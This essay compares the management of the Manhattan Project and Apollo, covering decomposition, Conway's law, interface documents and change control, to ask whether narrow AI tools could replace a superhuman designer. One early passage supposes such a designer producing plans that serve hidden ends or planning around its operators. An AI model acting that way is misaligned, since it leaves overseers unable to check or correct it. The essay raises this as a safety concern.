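# Apollo and the Manhattan Project as models of human integration: could an organisation replace a superhuman designer?

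## The question and the two programs in outline

The Manhattan Project was the United States' wartime program to build an atomic bomb. The Army ran it from 1942, and it produced the bombs that American aircrews dropped on Hiroshima and Nagasaki in August 1945. Apollo was the civilian program, run by the National Aeronautics and Space Administration (NASA) from 1961 to 1972, that landed people on the Moon. No single person designed the bomb or the Moon rocket. In both programs, managers divided the work among thousands of specialists, most of whom understood only their own part, and assigned other people to make the parts fit together.

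The two programs are also the basis for an argument about artificial intelligence. If thousands of human specialists could together build an atomic bomb and land people on the Moon, then perhaps people could do comparably large engineering projects by combining the work of many limited AI tools, without building one machine that designs better than all of humanity. The specialists were "ordinary" only in the sense that they were human. Enrico Fermi and Hans Bethe, two of the best physicists of the century, worked on the bomb. But the argument assumes only that neither of them could have done the job alone, which is true.

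### What the large task would be for

In AI safety, a *pivotal act* is an action that decisively ends the period in which someone could build an AI that destroys humanity. A *pivotal task* is the engineering job behind such an act. A better way of testing AI models would help, but it would not be a pivotal act because another group could still build the dangerous system. Researchers often use the destruction of every graphics processor (the chips on which developers train AI) in the world as a rough illustration of how much a pivotal act would have to change, though they do not recommend it.

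Even so, people use the term loosely. Raemon, a writer on the forum LessWrong, complained in *“Pivotal Acts” means something specific* that most people had picked the phrase up from context and never read its definition. The definition he quotes is wider than the one above, covering any action that will make a large positive difference a billion years from now. Andrew Critch, in *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes*, objects to the idea of a single act. He would rather see many people and institutions turn humanity off a dangerous path through many acts, though he grants that this takes more coordination. Apollo and the Manhattan Project don't fit either picture neatly, because each had many people working for one client towards one goal. An organisation modelled on them could carry out a pivotal act in the strict sense, so copying them would not by itself meet Critch's objection.

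A *weak pivotal act* is a pivotal act that an AI too limited to be dangerous could perform or make possible; researchers dispute whether any exists. The limited AI would be a *narrow AI tool*, a system that does one bounded kind of work and does not plan the whole project. AlphaFold, for example, predicts a protein's shape from its chemical sequence but has no part in deciding which protein a laboratory should make, or why. The opposite extreme is a *unified superhuman designer*, a single AI system able to hold and solve an entire design problem beyond what humans can do. It would choose the overall scheme, work out the parts, foresee how they affect one another and hand over a finished plan.

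One reason to avoid building the second kind of system is that people could not check its work. By hypothesis they could not have produced the plan themselves, so they would struggle to tell a good plan from one that served some other end. Another is that a system able to plan around physical obstacles could also plan around its operators. A third is that engineers normally learn by failing. Every rocket pioneer whom Johnson describes in *The Secret of Apollo*, a history of space management, had explosions before he had successes. If the first serious failure of a superhuman system left nobody able to correct it, engineers could not learn this way when they most needed to. Nobody has shown that such a designer would turn on the people who built it, but the case for avoiding it requires only that nobody can yet rule this out.

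### The Manhattan Project

Chemists in Berlin discovered in December 1938 that a uranium nucleus can split when a neutron strikes it, releasing energy and more neutrons that can split other nuclei in a chain reaction. President Roosevelt set up a committee on uranium in October 1939, and research grew slowly until the Army became involved. The Army established the Manhattan Engineer District in August 1942. *The Manhattan Project* (Gosling, 2010), the Department of Energy's official history, describes a hesitant summer under Colonel James Marshall, who put off buying an excellent site in Tennessee. On 17 September the Army put Leslie Groves, the engineer who had built the Pentagon, in charge of the project, and within two days he had acted to get the site. Groves reported to a small committee with members from the Army, the Navy and the Office of Scientific Research and Development, the agency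 through which Vannevar Bush had been directing the research.

A bomb needs one of two materials. Uranium-235 makes up about 0.7 per cent of natural uranium, and separating it from the rest is hard because the two forms differ only slightly in weight. Plutonium hardly exists in nature, so people have to make it in a nuclear reactor. Three main sites shared the work:

- Oak Ridge, Tennessee, enriched uranium. Tennessee Eastman operated an electromagnetic separation plant there, and two other plants, which worked by gaseous diffusion and thermal diffusion, supplied it with partly enriched material.
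- Hanford, in Washington state, made plutonium. The chemical company DuPont built and ran it.
- Los Alamos, New Mexico, designed and assembled the weapons under the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer.

All three drew on work at university laboratories. Ernest Lawrence's laboratory at Berkeley developed the electromagnetic method, a group at Columbia worked on gaseous diffusion, and Fermi's team produced the first self-sustaining chain reaction in Chicago on 2 December 1942. By then Groves had told DuPont to start design and construction. Los Alamos tested a plutonium bomb in the New Mexico desert on 16 July 1945. According to the K-25 Atomic History Center's *The Manhattan Project*, the Hiroshima bomb used Oak Ridge uranium, and the Nagasaki bomb, dropped three days later, used Hanford plutonium.

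The usual figure for the peak workforce is about 130,000 people, given for instance in the Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*. Wellerstein (2013), in *How many people worked on the Manhattan Project?*, used a once-secret personnel report that lists 125,310 contractor employees at the peak in June 1944. That number counts only the people employed at one time. Workers left constantly (construction at Hanford lost about a fifth of its people every month), and the contractors made over 600,000 hires by the end of 1946. Wellerstein estimates that about half a million people worked on the bombs before the war ended. The estimate applies one average replacement rate to the whole project and counts each hire as a different person, so it could be somewhat high.

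For the argument about AI, the work these people did matters more. Wellerstein's chart shows a couple of thousand people at most at Los Alamos, while the construction camp at Hanford alone housed 50,000 at its peak (Department of Energy, 2026). Most of the half million poured concrete, laid pipe or ran machines, and Gosling notes that many of them learned what they had been making when the radio reported Hiroshima. The people whose work a superhuman designer would replace were a much smaller group, even including the engineers at the contractors and in the university laboratories. The headline totals measure the labour of building the plants and are a poor guide to how many people the design took.

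### Apollo

President Kennedy asked Congress on 25 May 1961 to commit the country to landing a man on the Moon and bringing him back safely before the decade was out. James Webb led NASA for most of the years that followed. George Mueller took charge of human spaceflight in 1963 and brought in Samuel Phillips, an Air Force general who had managed the Minuteman missile, to direct Apollo.

The Apollo spacecraft had three modules with different jobs. The command module carried three astronauts and was the only part to return to Earth. The service module, attached behind it, held the main engine and the supplies of oxygen and power. The lunar module took two of the astronauts from lunar orbit to the surface and back. A three-stage rocket, the Saturn V, launched all three modules.

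NASA divided responsibility along similar lines. The Marshall Space Flight Center in Huntsville, Alabama, under Wernher von Braun, was responsible for the rocket. The Manned Spacecraft Center in Houston, under Robert Gilruth, was responsible for the spacecraft, the astronauts and mission control. Kurt Debus's launch center in Florida assembled and launched the vehicles. Companies did most of the detailed design and construction. Boeing made the first stage of the Saturn V, North American Aviation the second and Douglas the third. North American also made the command and service modules, and Grumman made the lunar module. Neil Armstrong and Buzz Aldrin landed on the Moon on 20 July 1969, and five more crews landed by December 1972.

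Johnson writes that the program "purportedly" involved 300,000 people working for 20,000 contractors and 200 universities in 80 countries. His caution is sensible. The figures imply an average of about fifteen people per contractor, and since they include firms as large as Boeing and Grumman, most of the other contractors must have been suppliers with only a handful of people on the work. I would rely on the figures only to show that Apollo was about as large as the Manhattan Project, or larger.

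### Systems engineering and systems management

*Systems engineering* is the work of defining a whole system, assigning requirements to its parts and checking that the parts work together. Vibration is one reason a rocket needs it. A rocket engine shakes the vehicle across a wide range of nearly random frequencies. The structure bends most easily at certain frequencies, which change as the fuel burns off. The shaking breaks joints, as well as electrical connections far from the engine. The propulsion, structural and electrical engineers can each do good work by the standards of their own field, and the rocket can still fail. Somebody has to decide how much shaking each part must survive, write that into its requirements and test the part on a shaking table.

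*Systems management* is broader and includes systems engineering. Johnson defines it as a set of structures and processes to "rapidly produce a novel but dependable technological artifact within a predictable budget". He traces each part of that definition to a group that fought for it: military officers wanted speed, scientists novelty, engineers a dependable product and managers a predictable cost. For vibration, systems engineering sets the limit that a circuit board must survive. Systems management also determines who trains and certifies the worker who solders the board, who watches the soldering, and whom that inspector reports to, so that neither the contractor nor an impatient official can pressure him. It also requires an engineer who wants to change the board to state how the change will affect the cost and the schedule.

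These procedures grew out of the missile programs of the 1950s, when some missiles failed more than half the time and Congress began to ask why. NASA took much of its version from the Air Force. Groves did not have these procedures in the 1940s, and *Project Management in Extreme Situations*, a study of the Manhattan case, rejects the common belief that modern project management began with his project.

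Johnson compares Apollo with Europa I, a European rocket that failed for the fourth time in a row on 3 July 1969, less than three weeks before Armstrong stepped onto the Moon. Its British first stage had flown well in its own tests. But the organisation responsible for the whole rocket could not let contracts or direct the technical work, and its member states guarded the data that other countries needed to join the stages. Every flight that tried to join them failed. The Europeans also had far less money and seven governments to satisfy, so the comparison cannot prove that the American procedures caused the American success, but it does show that competent teams with working parts can still fail to produce a working rocket.

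### Different starting points

The Manhattan Project and Apollo used different methods because the people who ran them started with different knowledge.

No known physics ruled out a Moon landing. Newton's laws gave the speeds a spacecraft had to reach, and engineers could say what each piece must do before they knew how to make it. They still had a great deal to find out. Johnson points out that mathematical analysis was of little help with unstable combustion inside a rocket engine, so von Braun's engineers tested the Saturn engines by setting off small bombs in the exhaust, knowing that an engine would pass if it recovered.

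When Groves took over, his scientists were still working out how much uranium-235 or plutonium a bomb would need, and he wrote later that they could vouch for their estimate only to within a factor of ten. By late 1942, Gosling recounts, Oppenheimer's group at Berkeley thought a bomb would take about twice as much material as it had seemed to need six months earlier. In the summer of 1943 Oppenheimer warned from Los Alamos, New Mexico, that it would take three times more than earlier estimates. Groves responded by doubling the electromagnetic complex at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, while workers were still building the first part of it.

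Lenfle (2011), in *The strategy of parallel approaches in projects with unforeseeable uncertainty*, takes the Manhattan Project as a leading example of unforeseeable uncertainty, in which planners cannot even list the things that might matter. His quotations from Henry Smyth, the physicist who wrote the government's public account of the project in 1945, are more persuasive evidence for this than the uncertainty about how much material a bomb would need, which was a question the physicists could at least write down. Smyth recalled that equally able physicists had made conflicting predictions in 1940. He also said that many items on the list of plutonium research planned at Chicago for 1943 were whole fields of investigation, which a small team could not expect to finish in a few months. Groves and his advisers had meanwhile decided to skip the pilot plants and go straight from the laboratory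 to full-scale production, so they were committing themselves to factories whose scientific basis was still incomplete.

The better precedent for a task with AI tools therefore depends on the task. If people can specify in advance what the finished thing must do, and the science behind it is settled, Apollo is the closer model, and narrow tools could conceivably take over some of the specialists' work. If not, people are closer to Groves's position in 1942 and would have to keep revising the list of parts while others were already building them.

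## Splitting a design so that people can work on it separately

*Decomposition* means splitting a design problem into parts that different people can work on mostly separately. Hardly any machine can be divided into completely independent parts. A rocket engine's vibration, for example, can affect the rest of the rocket. A manager therefore tries to divide the design so that each part has little effect on the others.

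### Strong links inside, weak links between

Simon (1962) gave this idea its standard form in *The Architecture of Complexity*. He calls a system *nearly decomposable* when the interactions inside its parts are strong and those between the parts are weak, though not negligible. His example is a building with perfectly insulated outer walls, fairly well insulated walls between the rooms, and thin partitions dividing each room into cubicles. If every cubicle starts at a different temperature, after a few hours the cubicles within each room have nearly the same temperature, but the rooms still differ. After several days the whole building is at one temperature.

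Simon draws two general properties from cases like this. In the short run each part behaves almost independently of the others. In the long run it depends on them only "in an aggregate way", so one thermometer per room is enough to predict how the building's temperatures will change. The second property is more useful to an engineering team. The people designing a fuel tank need only a few overall figures for the engine below it, such as its weight, its fuel consumption and how hard it shakes. They do need those figures, because the parts affect each other over time, just as heat eventually passes between rooms. A team that works alone for long enough will be wrong about the parts next to its own.

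Simon concedes that very few imaginable systems have this property, yet nature is full of ones that do. The scarcity matters for engineering because nobody can assume that an unbuilt machine will divide neatly. John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, bases an objection on this scarcity. Simon argues that such systems are common in nature because systems made of stable parts are the ones that have had time to form, and he illustrates this with a parable.

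### The two watchmakers

Hora and Tempus both make watches of about 1,000 parts. Tempus builds each watch as a single assembly, and an unfinished watch falls to pieces if he puts it down to answer the telephone. Hora builds units of ten parts that hold together, joins ten of these into a larger unit, and joins ten of the larger units into a watch. Each watch therefore takes 100 + 10 + 1 = 111 small assemblies of ten pieces each.

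Let p be the chance that the telephone rings while either man is adding a piece, and set it at 0.01. Tempus finishes a watch he has started with probability 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, which is about 44 in a million by Simon's figure, and each interruption costs him about 100 parts' worth of work. Hora finishes any one assembly with probability 0.99¹⁰, or about nine in ten, and an interruption costs him about five parts. Simon multiplies the three ratios:

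1/111 × 100/5 × 0.99¹⁰/0.99¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 4,000

On this estimate Tempus needs about 4,000 times as long per watch as Hora. The figure is roughly double what it should be, because it counts five parts for every attempt Hora makes, when his successful attempts take ten. To finish an assembly of n pieces, a watchmaker must handle ((1 − p)⁻ⁿ − 1)/p pieces on average. That comes to about 2.3 million for Tempus and about 1,170 for Hora's 111 assemblies, a ratio of nearly 2,000, which is still enough to put Tempus out of business.

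Hora's advantage depends heavily on p, however. If the telephone rings once in a thousand pieces, he is only about one and a half times as fast as Tempus. If it never rings, he is slower, because he handles 1,110 pieces to Tempus's 1,000. Splitting the watch adds 11 per cent more joining, so it saves time only if the work is interrupted often enough. In a large engineering project, the interruptions are mostly discoveries that force people to redo work, such as the rising estimates of how much material a bomb would need. A novel project has many of these, so the extra joining is usually worthwhile.

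The parable also assumes that Hora's units stay together once he puts them down. In engineering the nearest equivalent is a part that somebody can test by itself and then leave alone. Another of Simon's examples shows how much the test matters. A safe has ten dials with 100 settings each, and a thief trying combinations blindly would need about fifty billion billion attempts on average. If the safe is faulty and each dial clicks at its correct setting, he needs about 500. The division into dials helps him only if he can tell when each one is right.

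### The arithmetic of coordination

A group of n people contains n(n − 1)/2 pairs, so in a single pool of 1,000 people, 499,500 pairs might need to talk. The same people could instead work in 20 teams of 50, with any two teams dealing with each other only through one set interface, a boundary where they must agree. Apollo's managers wrote many of these agreements into signed interface control documents. Each team then has 1,225 pairs inside it, or 24,500 across all the teams, and there are 190 possible interfaces between teams. The total is 24,690, about a twentieth of the original number.

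| Arrangement of 1,000 people | Pairs inside teams | Interfaces between teams | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| One pool | 499,500 | 0 | 499,500 |
| 20 teams of 50 | 24,500 | 190 | 24,690 |
| 100 teams of 10 | 4,500 | 4,950 | 9,450 |
| 200 teams of 5 | 2,000 | 19,900 | 21,900 |

Smaller teams reduce the total up to a point, after which the added interfaces outnumber the conversations saved inside the teams. The totals are upper limits, since nobody in a pool of 1,000 really consults the other 999. The whole saving depends on the assumption that a single agreement between two teams of 50 can replace the 2,500 possible pairs of people across their boundary. If the split is bad and the agreement doesn't cover what the two teams need from each other, their members have to consult each other after all, usually late and in meetings.

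Interfaces also need people to manage them. Edward Merrow, whose consultancy keeps records on some 13,000 industrial projects, found that the size of the core team depends more on the number of subprojects than on the cost. In a passage from his book quoted in the online debate *How to partition teams to move fast?*, he puts the core team for a $2 billion gas plant extension at 20 to 35 people. Building two units of the plant instead of one adds nobody, but splitting a chemical complex of the same price into two subprojects adds 10 to 12.

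One side of that debate recommends dividing a project where the fewest quantities cross the boundary, so that one person can keep all the difficult trade-offs on each side in mind. The other side agrees that such divisions are excellent when they exist, but doubts that a manager can find them by thinking hard at the start. Once managers declare a split clean, people will also stop looking for solutions that cross it. One commenter argues that a problem already has natural divisions, which managers should discover rather than choose. That seems right about physics but a little too strong about engineering, because engineers can often move the divisions by choosing a different overall scheme, as NASA did in 1962.

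### How NASA found its split

When Kennedy announced the goal in May 1961, NASA had not decided how to reach the Moon. *Enchanted Rendezvous* (Hansen, 1995) describes three main options. In *direct ascent*, a giant rocket called Nova, with twelve million pounds of thrust, would send one large ship to land on the Moon and fly home. In *Earth-orbit rendezvous*, two smaller Saturn rockets would each launch a piece, and the pieces would join near the Earth before going on to land as one large ship. In *lunar-orbit rendezvous*, a single Saturn would send everything to orbit around the Moon, and only a small landing craft would go down to the surface and back.

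Earth-orbit rendezvous divides the launch but leaves the ship whole, while lunar-orbit rendezvous divides the ship itself according to what each piece has to do.

A small lander saves weight because a ship has to burn fuel to land anything on the Moon and more fuel to lift it off again, and all that fuel has to be carried from the Earth. The heat shield and the fuel for the journey home are no use on the surface. William Michael, an engineer at NASA's Langley laboratory, calculated in early 1960 that leaving such things in lunar orbit could save half the total weight or more. In 1948 a British engineer, H. E. Ross, had calculated a saving by a factor of 2.6. Michael's colleague John Houbolt, a specialist in aircraft structures, campaigned for the idea, and in December 1960 he told NASA's leadership that it would cut the load launched from the Earth by a factor of 2 to 2.5.

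Max Faget, a leading spacecraft designer, jumped up and said that Houbolt's figures lied. He had a serious objection, which von Braun shared at first. A separate lander needs its own pressurised cabin, more guidance equipment and its own electrical supply, and nobody had shown that the scheme would still save weight once these were added. The same objection applies to Hora's 110 extra pieces. Critics also feared for the crew. No one had ever joined two craft in space, and a failure near the Moon would leave astronauts in orbit with no way home. Houbolt answered that the other schemes had no means of rescue either, and that a second craft could serve as a lifeboat.

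For most of a year Houbolt failed to win support for his scheme. One committee ranked it a distant third. Houbolt was a member of the next committee, but its chairman refused to discuss the scheme because it lay outside the committee's terms, and told him to write a minority report. Hansen also points to the institutional interests of von Braun's centre in Huntsville, which built the rockets. Earth-orbit rendezvous would need more of them and might lead to a space station. In November 1961 Houbolt bypassed several managers and sent a nine-page letter to Robert Seamans, NASA's associate administrator, complaining that arbitrary ground rules had shut out a better plan, and Seamans had it looked into.

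Trying to design a single craft for both the Moon landing and re-entry seems to have persuaded the spacecraft engineers, by then moving to Houston, that separate craft were better. The command module had to survive re-entry, so its crew lay on their backs behind a heat shield, a hopeless position for picking a landing spot. Faget's group tried adding an outside porch, then a glass bubble like a helicopter's, and Faget later called the whole effort a mess. Using separate craft removed the conflict. The lander's builders could ignore the heat of re-entry and, because the Moon has no air, streamlining. Grumman's engineers eventually took out the seats and had the astronauts stand close to small windows.

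Von Braun surprised his own staff by endorsing the scheme on 7 June 1962. His closing remarks, which Hansen reprints, relied more on how the work could be organised than on weight. He conceded that Earth-orbit rendezvous seemed to offer a somewhat larger performance margin. But he thought the landing vehicle and the re-entry vehicle were the two most critical tasks in the spacecraft, and separating them would allow "completely parallel developments". He also expected the scheme to give "the cleanest managerial interfaces" between the centres and their contractors. He warned that too many interfaces eroded the authority of line managers and led to working panels and coordination meetings. NASA announced the choice on 11 July, over the opposition of the president's science adviser. Joseph Shea, the headquarters engineer who had gathered the studies, later called von Braun's change of mind "a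 major element in the consolidation of NASA", according to the agency's history *Chariots for Apollo*.

Participants later disagreed about how much Houbolt mattered. Gilruth, the head of the Houston centre, thought NASA would have chosen the scheme without him, while Seamans and George Low, who had led NASA's early planning for a landing, remembered little but resistance to it before his letter. Low also believed that Apollo would probably have failed by any other route. Von Braun took a milder view at the time, that all the options were feasible with enough time and money. Even if he was right, the choice of split decided whether NASA could meet Kennedy's date, and NASA made it before most of the specialists had parts to work on. Excellent heat-shield or engine engineers would have improved whichever ship NASA gave them, even if it was the wrong one, and the same would be true of narrow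 AI tools.

The clean split caused a problem that appeared only in April 1970, when an oxygen tank exploded on Apollo 13 and the crew used the lander as a lifeboat, as Houbolt had suggested was possible. The lander did not have enough canisters to remove carbon dioxide for three men. The command module had spare ones, but they were square and the lander's were round. Nobody had required them to match, so the crew had to build an adapter out of hoses, plastic bags and tape.

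### Conway's law

In his remark about managerial interfaces, von Braun treats the shape of the organisation as a reason for preferring one spacecraft to another. The programmer Melvin Conway generalised the point in *How Do Committees Invent?* (1968), arguing that an organisation can only produce designs that copy its own communication structure. Organising a team therefore settles part of the design, because it rules out some alternatives that would have to be worked out by people who have no channel between them. Conway recalls that the *Harvard Business Review* rejected the paper because he had not proved his thesis. Fred Brooks later cited the paper in *The Mythical Man-Month*, his book on managing software projects, and called its thesis Conway's law.

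Apollo nearly flew with an extra rocket stage that had entered the design largely because of where NASA's laboratories were. In early 1962, before Houston had accepted the separate lander, the plan was for the Lewis laboratory in Ohio to supply the landing rocket and Houston the craft on top of it. Astronauts would have to throttle the engine while hovering, which meant many connections between the two pieces and between the two centres. Faget told Hansen that his group proposed to avoid this by having Lewis build a simpler engine without a throttle, which would drop away a thousand feet above the surface. Houston would build a small extra stage for the rest of the descent, so that one centre controlled both sides of the difficult boundary.

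Manuel Sosa, Steven Eppinger and Craig Rowles tested the relation between design and organisation in *The Misalignment of Product Architecture and Organizational Structure in Complex Product Development* (2004). They studied a large commercial jet engine at Pratt & Whitney, designed by 54 teams, one for each major component. Experienced engineers identified which components depended on which others, and team members reported which other teams they had dealt with on technical matters. Of the 2,862 possible links (54 × 53, counting each direction separately), the engineers identified 569 design interfaces, and the teams reported 423 working interactions.

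The two maps overlapped in 349 places. Teams talked in 61 per cent of the cases where their components had an interface, and in only 74 of the 2,293 cases, about 3 per cent, where there was none. Communication therefore followed the design closely, but 220 interfaces had no matching conversation. These gaps were more common where the interface crossed from one of the engine's main subsystems to another. Some were probably harmless, because the engine developed from an earlier model and teams could rely on what they already knew, or because they could have passed messages through a third team. Some of the 74 unexpected conversations may point to dependencies missing from the experts' map.

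The study supports a weaker claim than Conway's. It shows that, in one mature product, teams tended to talk to each other when their components were connected. It can't show that the organisation determined the design, because Pratt & Whitney had arranged its teams around an engine layout it already knew. In the debate about partitioning teams, one commenter distinguishes a strong form of Conway's law, in which a design copies the organisation whatever the problem demands, from a weak form, in which the two only correspond, more coarsely or more finely. The jet engine is evidence for the weak form. If the strong form were true, the first organisation chart of a new kind of project would limit what its members could invent.

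### Groves's compartments

In the Manhattan Project, Groves drew many of the boundaries between parts of the work for secrecy. In his memoir *Now It Can Be Told*, he gave his rule that each man should know everything he needed for his own job and nothing else. He called this compartmentalisation and argued that it improved efficiency as well as security, because it made people "stick to their knitting". For much of the work, his argument was reasonable. Thousands of operators at Oak Ridge successfully kept needles on dials within the marked range without knowing that they were separating uranium.

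Weapon design was different because nearly every question about the bomb affected the others. Oppenheimer insisted that scientists at Los Alamos be able to discuss the whole problem, and he held a weekly colloquium for this. Groves disliked it, but he accepted a compromise in which the laboratory was fenced off and people inside could talk fairly freely. In Simon's terms, the wall went around the room instead of around each cubicle. One of the people inside was Klaus Fuchs, a physicist in the theoretical division, who gave the Soviet Union a detailed account of the plutonium bomb. Tighter compartments might have limited what he learned, though he needed much of it for his work on implosion.

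Secrecy still divided Los Alamos from Oak Ridge. *Los Alamos from Below*, a 1975 talk by Richard Feynman, who had been a theorist at Los Alamos, describes the result. The physicist Emilio Segrè was visiting Oak Ridge when he saw workers wheeling a large container of uranium solution. He asked whether they would handle it the same way once the uranium was enriched, and they saw no reason not to. Army officers knew roughly how much uranium-235 a bomb required, and had concluded that the plant would never hold that much in one place. They did not know that water slows neutrons down, so they split uranium-235 far more readily. By modern figures, a bare sphere of the metal needs about 50 kilograms to sustain a chain reaction, while less than one kilogram can be enough in water.

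Oppenheimer had Segrè survey the plant for places where material would collect, and groups at Los Alamos calculated what amounts were safe. Feynman then went to the plant to explain. Oppenheimer had told him what to say if the Army objected: Los Alamos could not accept responsibility for the plant's safety unless the people there knew how the reaction worked. The officer in charge gave permission to tell them. Feynman recalled that once the plant's engineers understood how neutrons behaved, they could redesign the process themselves.

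Feynman told the story thirty years later to an audience he wanted to amuse, and it was only his judgement that the plant would otherwise have had a disaster. But the hazard was real. In June 1958, enriched uranium solution ran into a drum of water at the Y-12 plant in Oak Ridge and started a chain reaction that exposed eight workers to radiation.

A list of safe quantities from Los Alamos would not have been enough for the plant, because the safe quantity changes with the amount of water, the shape of the container and what stands in the next room. Any list would have gone out of date whenever the engineers altered a pipe. They needed to understand the reasons for the limits, but nobody at the plant could have asked for them, because nobody there knew that these conditions affected safety. In 1943 and 1944 the warning came from a visitor who knew what the material was for. A narrow AI tool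 that receives only its own part of a design would be in the same position as the plant's workers, doing its job correctly with no grounds for raising an alarm.

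## Interface documents and the control of changes in Apollo

When two teams work separately, somebody has to write down what each must provide to the other and notice when either departs from the agreement. The Air Force learned this from its early missile failures. Johnson attributes many of them to problems at the interfaces between parts, though he gives no count. He adds that simple mismatches, such as a connector that did not fit or two circuits working at different voltages, were as likely as complex ones.

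Some interfaces depended on timing. When a rocket drops its first stage, the explosive charges that separate the stages have to fire in step with the valves and pumps that feed the engines. Engineers sometimes powered the timer from the engine's own pumps, so a badly timed signal could cut off the timer's power, and the stages might then collide or never part. A fault could also show up far from where it began. Ranger 6, a NASA probe, failed as it approached the Moon in February 1964. Engineers eventually traced the failure to the launch three days earlier, when propellant ignited outside the rocket and shorted some badly protected pins on a connector. The connector joined the rocket to ground equipment, but its circuits also ran to the spacecraft.

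Aircraft makers had managed with looser methods because they could fly a few prototypes dozens or hundreds of times before starting full production. Each missile could fly only once, so testing required a production line. The Air Force was also in a hurry, so it had contractors design, test and manufacture at the same time, a policy it called concurrency. The design therefore kept changing while missiles came off the line. After an explosion, engineers had to know which version of each part had been on board before they could start looking for the cause. Johnson describes how the engineers responded by introducing formal control over changes, and how managers added the estimates of cost and delay.

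The Air Force published its rules in the 375 series of manuals. In *The Saturn Management Concept*, a study of how NASA's Huntsville centre ran the Saturn V, Bilstein (1974) writes that NASA adopted a simplified version, with a control board at each level of management. George Mueller also brought in dozens of Air Force managers, including people who had used the rules, to work under Phillips. Not everybody at NASA welcomed this. Johnson recounts that von Braun, who was used to settling technical questions by consensus with his laboratory chiefs, asked for "a little more flexibility".

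### What an interface control document fixes

An *interface control document* is a signed document that sets the requirements both sides of an interface must meet. Neither side may change it alone. Where two parts bolt together, it gives the positions and sizes of the holes and the load the joint must carry. For a cable, it lists the wires and the voltage and signal on each. It can also cover procedures, such as which side switches on first. *Moonport*, NASA's history of the Apollo launch facilities, describes documents that covered software as well as hardware and stated the conditions in which the items on each side had to work. Neither team needs to know how the other meets its requirements. In Simon's account of nearly decomposable systems, one part depends on only a few overall figures about its neighbour, and the document records these.

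NASA sorted the interface documents into two levels. Level A covered boundaries between two NASA centres. For example, Houston was responsible for the command module and the Florida launch centre for the mobile service structure, a movable tower from which technicians reached the spacecraft on the launch pad, so the fit between the two needed a Level A document. Level B covered boundaries inside one centre's territory, often between different contractors' products. Huntsville had a Level B document for the joint between the Saturn V's third stage, made by Douglas, and the ring of guidance equipment on top of it.

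Panels of engineers from the different centres worked out the Level A requirements. When the members of a panel agreed, their proposal went to a change board. In Florida the board then sent a "request for impact" around the centre, asking each department whether the proposal would disrupt its work, what any modifications would cost, and when the operating and maintenance crews needed them. If the answers were acceptable, the board told the other centres to go ahead. Disputes that a panel could not settle went to the Panel Review Board, which NASA set up in August 1963 with the Apollo Program Director in Washington as chairman. Bilstein writes that once a document was in force, nobody could change it unless all the parties agreed.

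Interface documents and change control took work, so Apollo's designers tried to leave little that needed documenting. In *What Made Apollo a Success?*, a collection in which NASA's managers explained their methods, Low describes the boundary between the Saturn V and the spacecraft. Only about 100 wires crossed it, most of them for the emergency detection system. The power for any action came from the side where the action happened. A relay in the rocket could set off the motor that pulled the crew to safety, but the spacecraft's batteries supplied the current to fire it. One man could therefore understand the whole interface and work out what a change on either side would do.

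Low guessed that with ten times as many wires, the job would have taken a hundred people, or perhaps a thousand. He offered no calculation, but his lower figure is about right if the work grows with the number of pairs of wires that could affect each other. There are 4,950 pairs among 100 wires and 499,500 among 1,000, about a hundred times as many.

Getting people to finish the documents proved harder than drawing up the rules. By 1968 a backlog of "open", or unapproved, documents was worrying NASA officials. Boeing investigated in May and found two weaknesses at the Florida centre. People had put material unrelated to the interface into the documents, which made it harder for the centres to agree, and the approval process was so complicated that it wasted time. The centre overhauled its procedures and closed every document before the first crewed Apollo flight that October. While a document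 was open, one side could still change its design without breaking an agreement. This did not necessarily mean that something would fail to fit, since NASA had already launched two uncrewed Saturn Vs.

### One change from start to finish

The designs on either side of an interface kept changing too. *Configuration control* is the rule that people may alter an approved design only through a board that has considered the effects on everything else. Phillips introduced it across the program in a manual dated 18 May 1964. The Florida centre had trouble applying the scheme to work already in progress, and Rocco Petrone, who managed Apollo there, did not announce plans to use it until September 1965. Petrone later, as director of the whole program, issued the manual's replacement, NASA's *Apollo Configuration Management Manual* (1970), which added rules for computer programs and audits and reduced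 the required paperwork to what NASA considered the minimum.

An invented example shows how the rules worked. An aluminium bracket weighing 400 grams holds a box of guidance electronics to a wall of the lunar module. The Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), which designed Apollo's guidance equipment, is responsible for the bracket, and Grumman is responsible for the wall. In a shaking test, the bracket cracks near one of its bolts. An MIT engineer wants to make it thicker, which would increase its weight to 650 grams.

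An engineer who found a mistake in the drawing of a bracket could not just correct it, because the drawing belonged to a *baseline*, an approved description of the design from which NASA counted every later change. Apollo used three baselines, each recorded in approved specifications, and managers completed them piece by piece as the stages and modules took shape. The design of an item on any date was its baseline plus all the changes that the boards had approved and technicians had made since, so in principle anybody could find out what the bracket looked like in a given month.

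The engineer therefore writes a proposal and decides which class it belongs to. MIT Instrumentation Laboratory's *Technical Data Release Procedures* (1965) set out two classes. Class 2 was for changes that cost nothing and did not affect a part's fit or function, such as bringing a drawing into the standard format. Class 1 covered a long list of changes, including any that affected safety, price, contract weight, computer programs or another contractor's equipment, so a heavier bracket falls into Class 1. The laboratory sent doubtful cases through the full review, which reduced the temptation to call a change minor. The engineer must also state the change's *effectivity*, the units it applies to. He proposes to fit the new bracket from the third lander onwards, since the first two are for uncrewed tests.

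Other people then look for consequences. The bracket has to go down to the Moon and back up to lunar orbit, and the fuel for both trips adds to the weight. In round figures, the lander must change its speed by 2.1 kilometres a second to land and 1.85 to return, and its engines' exhaust leaves at 3.05 kilometres a second. The standard rocket equation gives the mass needed at the start of the descent for every kilogram that gets back to orbit:

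e^((2.1 + 1.85)/3.05) ≈ 3.65

The extra 250 grams therefore adds about 900 grams to the lander, most of it propellant. Grumman's engineers find that the thicker arm would touch a coolant pipe. A vibration specialist points out that a stiffer bracket vibrates at a higher frequency, so the electronics box needs another vibration test even though nobody has altered it. The new arm also needs longer bolts, so MIT and Grumman have to revise their interface document.

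The manufacturer then submits an *engineering change proposal* with a price and an estimate of eight weeks, including the new test. Under MIT's rules, the manufacturer's member of the board had to accept the new drawing as binding within the stated cost and dates. He could write conditions on the form if he could not yet tell what the change would involve and NASA accepted his reason.

An internal review board at MIT first examines the proposal to change the bracket. The proposal then goes to the laboratory's configuration control board, where members from MIT, the manufacturer and NASA must all approve it. NASA's member chaired the board and signed last. The laboratory expected everyone to finish discussing a change before the meeting, where members could question one another before accepting responsibility. Because the change also affects Grumman, it moves up to the spacecraft board in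 Houston. NASA had six levels of control, each with written criteria for sending a change to the level above. A change went to the top board in Washington if, for instance, it affected a launch date or the specification for Apollo as a whole, or cost more than a set amount.
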